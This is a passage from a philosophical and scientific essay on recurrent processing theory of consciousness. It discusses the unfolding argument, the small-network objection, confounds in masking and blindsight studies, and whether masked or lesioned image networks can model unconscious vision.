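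RPT-1 does not distinguish lateral from top-down loops, whereas Lamme attributes perceptual organisation specifically to feedback connections between cortical areas. BLresnet34 has only lateral loops, so it satisfies RPT-1 but may lack the kind of recurrence that Lamme considers important. BLT has both kinds of loop, though the experiments with it measured only object categorisation.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a still weaker, "pure" version of the theory, in which a system may be conscious if it has structured feedback that lets it reprocess information, whatever that information is about. Phua's agents would satisfy this version because they have a recurrent memory unit. It is doubtful that they satisfy RPT-1, which requires recurrence in an input module, because the encoder that processes their view of the grid is feedforward.

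### The unfolding argument

All these readings assume that evidence could show recurrence to be essential for consciousness. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, deny this. Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that depend ultimately on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system that produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and the reverse is also true.
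3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that some internal activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

On this argument, anyone who identifies consciousness with recurrence must either accept that the feedforward copy could be conscious, which makes their theory false, or insist that it is not, in which case no experiment can support the theory and it is unscientific.

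Doerig and colleagues illustrate this with a surgeon who replaces the parts of a patient's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same nerve impulses as the original tissue, so the patient still says that they hear the rain. They apply the same reasoning to the masking of texture-defined squares. A feedforward system could report the square without a mask and deny seeing it with one, exactly as people do, yet it would be unconscious in both cases according to recurrent processing theory. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the masking experiment by Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme cannot support the theory.

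That conclusion seems too strong. The experiment is evidence that late brain activity accompanies people's reports more closely than early activity does. It can't show whether the loops themselves matter or only the function they perform, because the human brain uses loops to perform that function.

The algorithmic reading avoids part of the argument. An unrolled copy repeats the same weights in every layer, so it also has algorithmic recurrence, and the theory implies the same conclusion about the copy as about the original. But the second premise does not depend on unrolling. Mathematicians have proved that a feedforward network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if the layer is wide enough. A copy of this kind has no repeated layers, so it would be unconscious on the algorithmic reading, even though its reports would match those of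 the original.

Doerig and colleagues exempt theories that identify consciousness with a function. Global workspace theory is one example, because a feedforward network can broadcast information as the theory requires by copying it from one layer to the next, where other processes can read it. Recurrent processing theory could also be exempt if its supporters identified consciousness with perceptual organisation, however a system achieves it. They would then have to give up the claim that a feedforward network can never be conscious.

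### Replies to the argument

One reply to Doerig and colleagues is that a recurrent network that can run indefinitely has no single unrolled copy, because a copy with 50 layers reproduces only 50 steps. This is true, but their argument needs only a long enough copy for each experiment, and one always exists because every experiment ends.

The copies are also much larger. Unrolling a network of 1,000 units over 50 steps takes 50,000 units. Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward systems usually need many more neurons, though they mention image recognition as an exception. They argue that brains are recurrent because brains have to fit inside a skull. Recurrence could then be a good marker of consciousness in people even if consciousness doesn't consist of recurrence.

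Supporters of the theory can defend it by narrowing the range of systems it has to explain. In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) recommend that researchers limit the systems on which they build a science of consciousness, rather than the methods they use. No human brain is purely feedforward, so a theory of human consciousness may not need to account for one that is. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of people, but it is less helpful for judging artificial networks, because they are not among the systems whose study supports the theory.

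Other critics reject the fourth premise. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, defend theories based on causal structure, or how a system's parts affect one another. According to *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blogger's summary of their reply, they think it is fair to use what we know about a person's internal structure when comparing that person with an unfamiliar system. If internal measurements can count as evidence, two systems with the same behaviour can be told apart, and the dilemma disappears.

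Researchers do something similar with patients who cannot communicate. They find a brain signal that accompanies consciousness in people who can report it, then look for that signal in the patients. This is reasonable because the two groups have similar brains. A feedforward copy of a person is a different case, because its reports would suggest that it is conscious, while its lack of recurrence would suggest, under recurrent processing theory, that it is not. No human experiment has included such a conflict, so the human data do not show whether to trust the reports or the structure.

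A supporter could insist that the theory is about causal structure. The copy would then lack consciousness because it lacks loops, whatever it reports. Doerig and colleagues call this circular, since the only reason to believe it is the theory itself. They add that rival theories of causal structure would also conflict with each other, and no experiment could choose between them. One such rival is integrated information theory, which assigns a system a number, φ, for how far its parts work as an integrated whole.

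Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) further argue, in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, that if a copy without experience gives the same reports as a person, experience seems to make no difference to what anyone reports. But supporters of these theories need to trust reports of experience to have any evidence. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who denies that the copy is conscious, though not for someone who treats recurrence only as a marker of consciousness in brains.

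### Hoel's two requirements

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, describes the dispute more generally, building on earlier work with Johannes Kleiner. To test a theory of consciousness, an experimenter compares the theory's predictions, based on a system's internal workings, with inferences from the system's behaviour.

Suppose a volunteer reports a masked target on 60 of 100 trials, and recordings show recurrent activity on those same 60 trials. The predictions of recurrent processing theory then match the reports on every trial. If the volunteer is replaced with a feedforward copy that gives the same reports, the theory predicts that the copy sees nothing, so the predictions conflict with the reports on those 60 trials. Hoel concludes that such substitutions falsify the theory before anyone runs an experiment.

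A theory has the opposite problem if it defines seeing a target as reporting it, because its predictions could then never disagree with the reports and no result could count against it. A good theory therefore has to tie its predictions to behaviour closely enough to survive substitution, while still allowing reports to contradict them.

Hoel thinks that theories based on continual learning can meet both requirements. He cites a proof by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a feedforward network with fixed weights cannot stand in for a recurrent network whose connections keep changing. Hoel points out that the proof does not establish whether the recurrence or the learning prevents the substitution. Whether substitution is possible also depends on the substitute's input. A learner's answer on trial 500 may depend on the previous 499 trials, so a fixed network that receives only the current trial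 cannot copy it. A fixed network that received the whole history on every trial could, at least in a finite experiment.

Hoel directs the disproof at language models, whose weights stay fixed in use. In principle, a table listing an output for every possible input could replace such a model, and Hoel argues that no testable theory could count the table as conscious. The image networks described earlier also had fixed weights during the masking and lesion experiments, and the number of possible digital images is finite, so a table could replace them too. If Hoel is right, adding loops to these networks brings them no closer to consciousness unless they also keep learning.

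The disproof depends on two debatable assumptions. It treats a table's answers as just as good a sign of consciousness as the same answers from a network, even though we know the table only looks them up. It also assumes that an untestable theory is false. Hoel says that without the second assumption, the conclusion would only be that no informative theory could count these systems as conscious, which leaves open whether they are.

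### The small-network argument

A different objection concerns how many loops are enough, if loops matter. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, point out that two neurons that send signals to each other form a recurrent system. If recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, this pair must be conscious, which hardly anyone would accept. Herzog et al. raise the same problem for other proposals, such as synchronised activity, which needs only three neurons.

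Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner argue that requiring more neurons does not solve the problem. They see no reason why ten billion neurons in a chain, each connected only to its immediate neighbours, should be conscious if three are not. Requiring complex connections does not solve it either, because they can meet one published measure of complexity with nine neurons. Nor does requiring attention, which a model can include by giving the network one extra input.

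Another answer is to accept the result and say that small networks have a tiny amount of consciousness. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner attribute this view to Lamme's 2006 paper. They ask whether connecting two small conscious networks would produce one consciousness, leave two, or create a new one for every loop. A brain contains an enormous number of loops, and the theory would have to explain why a person seems to have only one stream of experience.

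The same difficulty arises within the brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that recurrence is everywhere in the brain, including in circuits that nobody associates with consciousness. Something besides recurrence has to distinguish the circuits involved in consciousness from the rest.

Perceptual organisation is the theory's best candidate for this extra ingredient, because two neurons cannot represent a scene. But a small network can do a surprising amount. Take six lower units in a row, each looking at one line segment. A segment that slants left gives an input of +1, and one that slants right gives −1. If the two middle segments slant right and the others slant left, the inputs are +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1. One upper unit averages them, which gives 2/6, or about 0.33, and sends the result back to be subtracted from each lower unit's input. Ignoring signs, the strength of each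 lower unit's response is:

| Response | Background units | Figure units |
|---|---|---|
| First, before feedback | 1 | 1 |
| Second, no mask | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Second, after a mask of six left-slanting segments | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first response is equally strong everywhere, while the second is stronger for the figure unless a mask arrives before the feedback. Seven units with a top-down loop reproduce both the later enhancement that Lamme recorded in V1 and its loss under masking.

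RPT-2 requires a network to represent a scene of objects in space, and Lamme's supporters could say that this network only marks a figure. That is fair, but they would then have to say how rich a scene must be. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner similarly ask which connections or what degree of complexity would be sufficient, and why. They suspect that recurrence is necessary only in a trivial sense, because conscious perception seems to take a few hundred milliseconds and single neurons hold a signal too briefly to span that time without loops.

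Lamme has argued that recurrent processing in the brain may involve a special neural mechanism, and he suggested a biological reading of the theory to Butlin and colleagues. On this reading, recurrence matters because it recruits particular neurotransmitters and receptors that help connections between neurons change. This rules out all artificial networks, though two living neurons with the right receptors might satisfy the theory.

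Alternatively, the theory may explain only what makes a visual state conscious in a creature that is already capable of consciousness. Two neurons in a dish would then lack the background conditions for consciousness. This is probably the easiest version to defend, since all the evidence comes from people and animals. But the theory doesn't specify those conditions, so we can conclude little about machines from this version.

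### Which reading masking studies could test

Researchers simulate masked networks on ordinary computers, so these networks have no implementational recurrence and cannot test a reading of the theory that requires it. They also cannot test the biological reading, for which drug experiments are more relevant. Lamme cites a 2013 experiment in which ketamine impaired people's ability to integrate visual features. Ketamine blocks a type of receptor involved in changing the connections between neurons.

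Masking studies are more informative about the algorithmic reading, at least as an account of human vision. If networks that repeat the same operation matched people better than equally large networks with separate weights, that would suggest that repetition helps explain how people recognise pictures. So far, networks with extra depth instead of repetition have matched people about as well.

Masking experiments bear most directly on the reading that combines both indicators, which predicts that people should keep information about a masked image's features and categories but lose the organisation of the scene. A researcher could train a recurrent network to report the slant of individual lines, name each object and mark its outline, then test it with masks at different stimulus onset asynchronies (SOAs). If the network marked outlines incorrectly at SOAs where it still reported slants and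 names correctly, and people showed the same pattern, it would reproduce the division that Lamme describes.

The unfolding argument implies that some feedforward network could show the same pattern, so a useful experiment would give recurrent and feedforward networks the same limited number of units. If only the recurrent network could organise a scene, that would support the view that brains need loops to do so, but not the view that the loops themselves make this processing conscious.

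## Is a masked or lesioned network an unconscious condition?

In an unconscious condition, people process a stimulus without experiencing it. This condition is useful only in comparison with one in which they do experience the stimulus. The experimenter needs evidence about which condition is which, and the processing in both should otherwise be as similar as possible, or the differences between them may have nothing to do with consciousness.

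An experimenter can easily compare a network with and without a mask, or before and after a lesion, while holding everything else constant. For example, they can run two exact copies of a network on the same picture, cut one connection in one copy and restore it afterwards, which nobody can do with a brain. But there is no independent evidence that either copy experiences the picture.

With people, the evidence that a stimulus was consciously seen comes mainly from what they say. The experimenter has seen squares and has the same kind of brain as the volunteer, so the experimenter has good reason to believe a volunteer who reports seeing one. A network can have an output labelled "seen", but training determines when the network produces it, and the label adds no evidence that the network consciously saw anything.

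Researchers face a milder version of this problem with infants. The Transmitter's *Babies bees and bots on the hunt for markers of consciousness* discusses a brain response called the global effect. After people repeatedly hear three identical tones followed by a different one (AAAB), four identical tones (AAAA) break the pattern, and the brain responds to the break. Some researchers treat this response as a marker of consciousness, and it occurs in three-month-olds, newborns and perhaps fetuses past 35 weeks. The article's author has relied on such data but warns that a marker of consciousness in adults may not be one in infants. An image network differs from an adult far more than a newborn does, so a marker that works in people is even less reliable when applied to a network.

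A drop in a network's performance under a mask is therefore compatible with experience in both conditions or in neither. If the network never experiences anything, it processes pictures unconsciously with or without a mask, so comparing the two conditions cannot show how conscious and unconscious processing differ. A supporter of recurrent processing theory could call the unmasked condition conscious because the network's recurrent loops are running. But then the comparison could not test the theory, because the theory would already have been used to label the conditions.

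### Accuracy and reports fall together

Masking is also a problem in studies of people because it usually lowers accuracy along with awareness, which is why Fleming called for controls. A simple model observer shows how this happens. Suppose the observer judges on each trial whether a line tilts left or right. Its visual system produces one number, which averages +S for a right tilt and −S for a left tilt, with a standard deviation of N. The observer answers "right" if the number is above zero and "left" if it is below. It also reports "seen" if the number is more than 1.5 away from zero, and "guessed" otherwise.

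| Condition | Signal (S) | Noise (N) | Correct | "Seen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 2 | 1 | 98% | 69% |
| Mask | 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 18% |
| Larger signal and noise | 1 | 2 | 69% | 51% |

Here the mask only weakens the signal, yet "seen" reports fall from 69% to 18%. Any activity that grows with the signal will also be weaker under the mask. A researcher who compared the first two conditions could easily mistake that activity for a sign of consciousness, when it reflects only how well the observer can tell the lines apart.

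The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026) prompted a discussion of this problem with Michel and Lau. Michel says he could easily design an experiment that found no unconscious Pavlovian conditioning, which is learning that a signal predicts an event. He would make the signal barely visible and follow it with a strong noise mask. The experiment would seem to show that conditioning requires consciousness, although there is good evidence that it does not, because the mask would have left too little signal for anyone to learn from, consciously or not.

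The masked networks described earlier have the same problem. Tang's network, for example, was less accurate when the mask came earlier. Even if it had a "seen" output that also fell with earlier masks, that output might reflect only the strength of the remaining signal.

### Equal accuracy with different reports

One remedy is to find two conditions in which people do equally well but report seeing the target more often in one than in the other. Metacontrast suits this because two SOAs on opposite sides of its U-shaped curve can give the same accuracy.

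Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, used this method in the experiment that Phillips discusses. They showed volunteers a square or a diamond, followed by a mask whose inner edges met the edges of the shape. The volunteers first said which shape it was, then whether they had seen it or guessed. They were equally accurate at SOAs of 33 and about 100 ms, but differed in how often they reported seeing the shape. Lau and Passingham called this difference relative blindsight because awareness did not disappear at either SOA.

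Lau and Passingham also recorded brain activity with fMRI. According to extracts in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006), only the middle part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active at the longer SOA. When they compared correct answers with errors, they found differences across much of the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex. Some of the parietal activity that earlier experimenters had often linked to consciousness may instead reflect accuracy.

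The result fits somewhat poorly with recurrent processing theory, which would place the difference in visual cortex. However, fMRI is too slow to distinguish the feedforward sweep from the recurrence that follows it, so it could easily have missed a difference there.

Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, repeated the experiment without the brain scans. Thirty students completed 84 trials at each of eight SOAs. They were about equally accurate at 35 and 105 ms (p = 0.57 for the difference), but they reported seeing the target less often at 35 ms (p < 0.005).

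Jannati and Di Lollo attribute the difference to the cues people used. At the short SOA, the blend of target and mask contains four small black triangles, and people can work out the shape from their positions. At the long SOA, they see the shape itself. If the triangles are less conspicuous than the shape, people may be less willing to say they saw the target, even though both cues lead to the right answer equally often.

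The test used a display with the same cue at every SOA. The target was two columns of three dots with one dot missing, and the mask was more columns of dots on either side. Twenty-two students said which column had the gap. Accuracy was about the same at SOAs of 28 and 250 ms, and also at 56 and 112 ms. The share of "seen" reports was also about the same within each pair.

Reports also varied with the wording of the instructions. In the dot experiment, students were instructed to press one button if they "actually saw" the target. Jannati and Di Lollo changed this to "think that you saw" for another 11 students, who gave more "seen" answers (p = 0.02) but were no more accurate.

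Balsdon and Azzopardi also repeated Lau and Passingham's experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight*. The effect disappeared when they measured performance with a forced-choice task that removes response bias.

These results make the original finding an unreliable standard for a network to meet. They do not rule out relative blindsight, because a null result from 22 people with a different display is weak evidence that no difference exists.

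It is also an easy standard to meet. In the table above, the masked observer and the one with larger signal and noise are both 69% correct, but they report "seen" on 18% and 51% of trials. The second observer has no better information, but its larger values exceed the same limit of 1.5 more often. Webb and colleagues' undamaged networks were likewise more confident about strong, noisy digits than about faint, clean ones that they recognised equally well. Those networks were feedforward, so equal accuracy with different reports does not show that a network is recurrent.

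A more demanding standard would be above-chance performance under masking with no awareness at all, which *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* calls absolute blindsight. It is doubtful that masks can produce this in healthy people. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes an experiment by Peters and Lau in which people judged the tilt of masked stripes in two intervals and bet on their answers. People began to answer above chance at about the same point as their bets began to show awareness.

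### Blindsight as a better comparison

Lau now argues, with Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang and Joseph LeDoux, that the whole field relies too much on comparisons like masking. In *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science* (*Neuron*, May 2026), they argue that most recent claims about consciousness in animals, fetuses, lab-grown brain tissue and AI depend on markers that track a general capacity to process information rather than experience itself. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?*, such markers may also be of limited use for deciding between theories.

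The criticism by Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues covers masking, binocular rivalry (in which each eye sees a different image and awareness alternates) and the detection of very faint stimuli. According to a figure caption in AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?*, making a stimulus invisible in these ways often prevents the brain from processing it properly, as well as abolishing the experience. The researchers want studies to use cases in which the experience disappears but most of the processing remains, such as blindsight and hemispatial neglect (a failure to notice things on one side). They do not try to settle whether any machine is conscious.

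The Brighter Side of News' *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* describes how Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues apply the argument to machines. A photodiode, a simple light sensor, can detect a signal near its threshold, and neural networks can learn to behave flexibly. People who accept such abilities as signs of consciousness in animals often reject them in machines. The researchers take this inconsistency as a reason to distrust the criteria.

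Work with monkeys gives some support for preferring blindsight. According to a summary of Michel's 2026 paper *Consciousness doesn’t do that*, monkeys with blindsight learned to move their eyes to a hidden area by using a cue in the blind field. They kept searching for the area after they had found it, which suggests they did not know the cue had appeared. Masking experiments had suggested that this kind of learning requires consciousness. Michel explains the difference by arguing that masks ruin the signal, while blindsight leaves it fairly strong.

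Schwitzgebel objects to the demand for equal accuracy. Michel and Lau hold that researchers studying either consciousness or the ability to discriminate should control for the other, because one can change without the other. Schwitzgebel replies that height can also change without bone length, since people are 1 to 2 cm taller in the morning than at night. Even so, a study of whether height helps in basketball shouldn't hold bone length constant, because bone length makes up most of height. If discriminating a stimulus is likewise part of being conscious of it, as global workspace theory may imply, then matching accuracy removes part of the phenomenon being studied.

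Michel answers that performance and consciousness can separate widely in vision, with very weak performance in some conscious cases and very high performance in some unconscious ones. He adds that even workspace theorists have to allow for some discrimination before information reaches the workspace, so they should also worry about masks that weaken the signal early.

Michel is clearly right about masks that leave almost nothing to process. But Schwitzgebel's point also applies to recurrence. Suppose feedback separates an object from its background, making the object both conscious and easier to name. An experimenter who picks conditions with equal accuracy will then tend to pick ones where feedback differs little, and will underestimate its effect on consciousness. Results with and without matching accuracy are therefore both useful.

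Blindsight also has measurement problems. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* cites studies in which blindsight seemed to disappear when patients could report four levels of clarity instead of only "seen" or "not seen". Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, likewise attributes reports of high-level cognition without awareness to faulty measurement.

Even a finer scale does not remove the problem of caution. Fahrenfort and colleagues, in *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, point out that shifts in people's criterion distort estimates of conscious and unconscious processing together. A cautious person reports some faintly visible targets as unseen, which makes unconscious processing look stronger than it is. The same person reports only the clearest targets as seen, so conscious processing looks stronger too.

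Lesioned networks come closer than masked ones to what Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues want. The network with simulated V1 damage and the agents without their self-model both still answered well once their confidence had become uninformative. But a patient with blindsight can compare the blind field with the sighted one, and reports experience only in the sighted one. That comparison justifies calling vision in the blind field unconscious. Only the experimenter compares the lesioned network with its intact copy, and nobody knows whether the intact copy experienced anything.

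### Starting from networks that see nothing

Researchers can also assume that no network has visual experience and use blindsight to investigate what networks lack, as Bensemann, Bao and colleagues (2021) do in *Relating Blindsight and AI*. They treat blindsight as a diminished form of visual experience. They look at what patients do badly in the blind field, hoping to find processes that accompany experience and that engineers could add to image networks.

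Their review suggests that patients have particular trouble with tasks that require combining information. Patients could identify an equilateral triangle but not say whether it pointed up or down. They could follow one moving object but not judge the overall direction of a group of objects moving in different ways. They could recognise simple emotions in faces but not complex ones such as guilt or arrogance.

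Vision in the blind field also had some advantages. GY located targets faster there than in his sighted field. In another experiment, patients reached for an object that an illusion made look larger or smaller than it was. They opened their hands to fit its real size, whereas people with normal vision open theirs to fit the apparent size.

Bensemann and colleagues attribute much of this to information not reaching the global workspace, where sharing it would make answers more accurate but slower. They propose that image networks might benefit from learning what to attend to before learning their main task, and from sharing results among several tasks, even apparently unrelated ones. They also review research in which attention mechanisms improved artificial vision.

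These are reasonable engineering ideas, but the argument from blindsight to experience has the same confound as masking. Damage to V1 removes detailed visual information as well as experience, and the lost detail may explain many of the errors. Bensemann and colleagues themselves suggest that patients place lights inaccurately because they cannot see fine boundaries. To learn what experience contributes, a researcher would have to give the sighted field equally poor information and look for abilities that still differ.

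Ordinary networks also don't share the patients' weaknesses. A small convolutional network can easily learn to tell whether a triangle points up or down, a task the patients fail. If that network has no visual experience, as Bensemann and colleagues assume, the task does not require experience. The more such tasks networks learn, the harder it becomes to explain the patients' failures by their lack of experience.

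For the same reason, improving a network in this way would not show that it had gained experience. On their assumption, an image network is unconscious whether or not the experimenter has masked or damaged it.

### Model or instance

Whether that assumption is right depends partly on what consciousness is. A computer simulating an adding machine really adds, but one simulating a storm produces no rain. Philosophers disagree about which of these a simulation of conscious vision would resemble.

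Functionalists think a mental state depends on what its parts do and how they interact, whatever they are made of. On this view, a network with the right mechanism would really have conscious vision, just as an adding machine really adds, rather than only simulate it. If a mask then stopped that mechanism while other processing of the image continued, the masked network would be a true unconscious condition.

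Dehaene and Naccache (2026) come close to this position in a commentary on work at the AI company Anthropic. They write that, by the standards of workspace theory, the machine studied "approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing". They also urge caution, because the machine differs from people in its anatomy and sense of self, and has no body or lasting memory of events.

The functionalist standard is harder to meet than it may seem, because it concerns the network's mechanism rather than its score. A network could match human performance at every SOA through the wrong mechanism, or have the right mechanism and match human performance poorly because its vision is worse. Functionalists who accept recurrent processing theory would want to know whether a network such as BLresnet34 organised the scene before the mask arrived, as well as whether it named the object.

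Others hold that consciousness needs biology. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends such a view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do and separates it from consciousness, so a network that recognises masked pictures as well as people do has shown only intelligence. If Seth is right, the network is unconscious with or without the mask, just as a simulated storm is dry at any wind speed. Masking the network may still help predict how masking affects people.

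This view explains why success at a task is weak evidence of consciousness, and it fits the fact that every undisputed case of consciousness is a living creature. But everything we know to be conscious also has neurons and a recurrent brain. Masking experiments on people cannot show which of these features matter for consciousness, because every volunteer has all of them. Masking experiments on networks could show this only if we had some way to tell whether the network is conscious.

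Most of the researchers described earlier use networks only as models, which commits them to neither side. A model has to predict people's behavior or brain activity, whether or not it experiences anything. The present experiments justify only this use. The functionalists could still be right, since a model of a mechanism might also be an instance of it.

### Fitting the human results

Even as a model, a network can match human results without explaining them. Jannati and Di Lollo's replication produced 16 average scores, one for accuracy and one for "seen" reports at each of eight SOAs. A model with a separate adjustable setting for each score could reproduce all 16 perfectly without explaining any of them. A network with millions of weights has far more freedom to fit the scores if its training includes human results.

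The worst case would be a network trained directly on people's "seen" and "guessed" answers to masked pictures, because it would learn to give those answers with or without loops. Webb and colleagues trained confidence on whether the network's own answers were right. This is less of a problem because the labels contain nothing about human reports, but it makes accurate confidence in the intact network unsurprising.

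Researchers can also build the result into the design, as they did with the removable self-model. They may also fit models to a pattern that comes from the limits of the accuracy scale, as they did with the rival models of lingering masks.

### A stronger test

A better experiment would start with a recurrent network that had never received masks, human ratings or labels marking its own answers as right or wrong. It could train on short sequences, some in which a picture appears at varying contrast and then vanishes, and others with no picture. The network would learn to name the object and to indicate whether a picture had appeared. The second answer would be the counterpart of "seen" or "guessed", but it would be only a judgment about the screen, whereas people's reports are supposed to be about their experience.

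The researchers would then have to specify the dissociation they expect before testing for it. Jannati and Di Lollo's displays provide a useful first check. With squares and diamonds, the network should output "present" less often at an SOA of 35 ms than at 105 ms, despite equal accuracy. With the dots, it should show no such difference between the matched SOAs. The researchers would have to use the same step duration for both displays. Because those human results are already public, they should also publish the network's predictions for a new display before showing it to people.

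Human experiments routinely match accuracy across conditions. In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, 30 people looked for illusory triangles either under a mask or during the attentional blink. The experimenters adjusted the mask's contrast until people did equally well in both conditions, but EEG still showed that the two impairments had different neural mechanisms. Two conditions can therefore produce equal scores from different states, so matched conditions are worth comparing.

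The adjustment can introduce a new difference, though. *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* reports an experiment with 43 people in which mask contrast varied from person to person. People with stronger masks tended to discriminate the targets less well (r = −0.40). The experimenters had to remove this effect statistically before they could link activity in object-selective visual cortex to performance on targets that people called invisible. Network researchers can avoid this by giving every network the same mask, or by matching accuracy twice, once by changing the mask and once by fading the target.

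Networks also allow much closer matching. Thirty people with 84 trials each give 2,520 answers per SOA. At an accuracy near 70%, the standard error from chance alone is about 0.9 percentage points, before allowing for differences between people. With 100,000 pictures, which a network can process quickly, the standard error is about 0.14 points. The researchers should also measure the size of the signal and the noise in the network's activity. Otherwise, a difference in reports might have the same explanation as in the last two rows of the table of simple observers.

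The experiment also needs a feedforward control with the same number of units and the same training. An ordinary feedforward network keeps no trace of the target, so the control would receive the last several frames together as one input. This would give it the same information as the recurrent network without any loops.

If both networks predicted the human reports, recurrence would not be needed to explain them. If only the recurrent network did, and cutting its feedback during a trial changed its "present" answers without changing its accuracy, recurrence would be a good explanation of why people's reports differ when their accuracy does not. If neither did, the human effect would probably depend on something both networks lacked, such as a separate process that monitors the visual system.

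Reproducing masking and blindsight in a network would give functionalists a specific mechanism to assess, but it would give people who think consciousness needs biology no reason to change their minds. The network's "present" answers would still not be evidence of experience, because its training would fully explain them.
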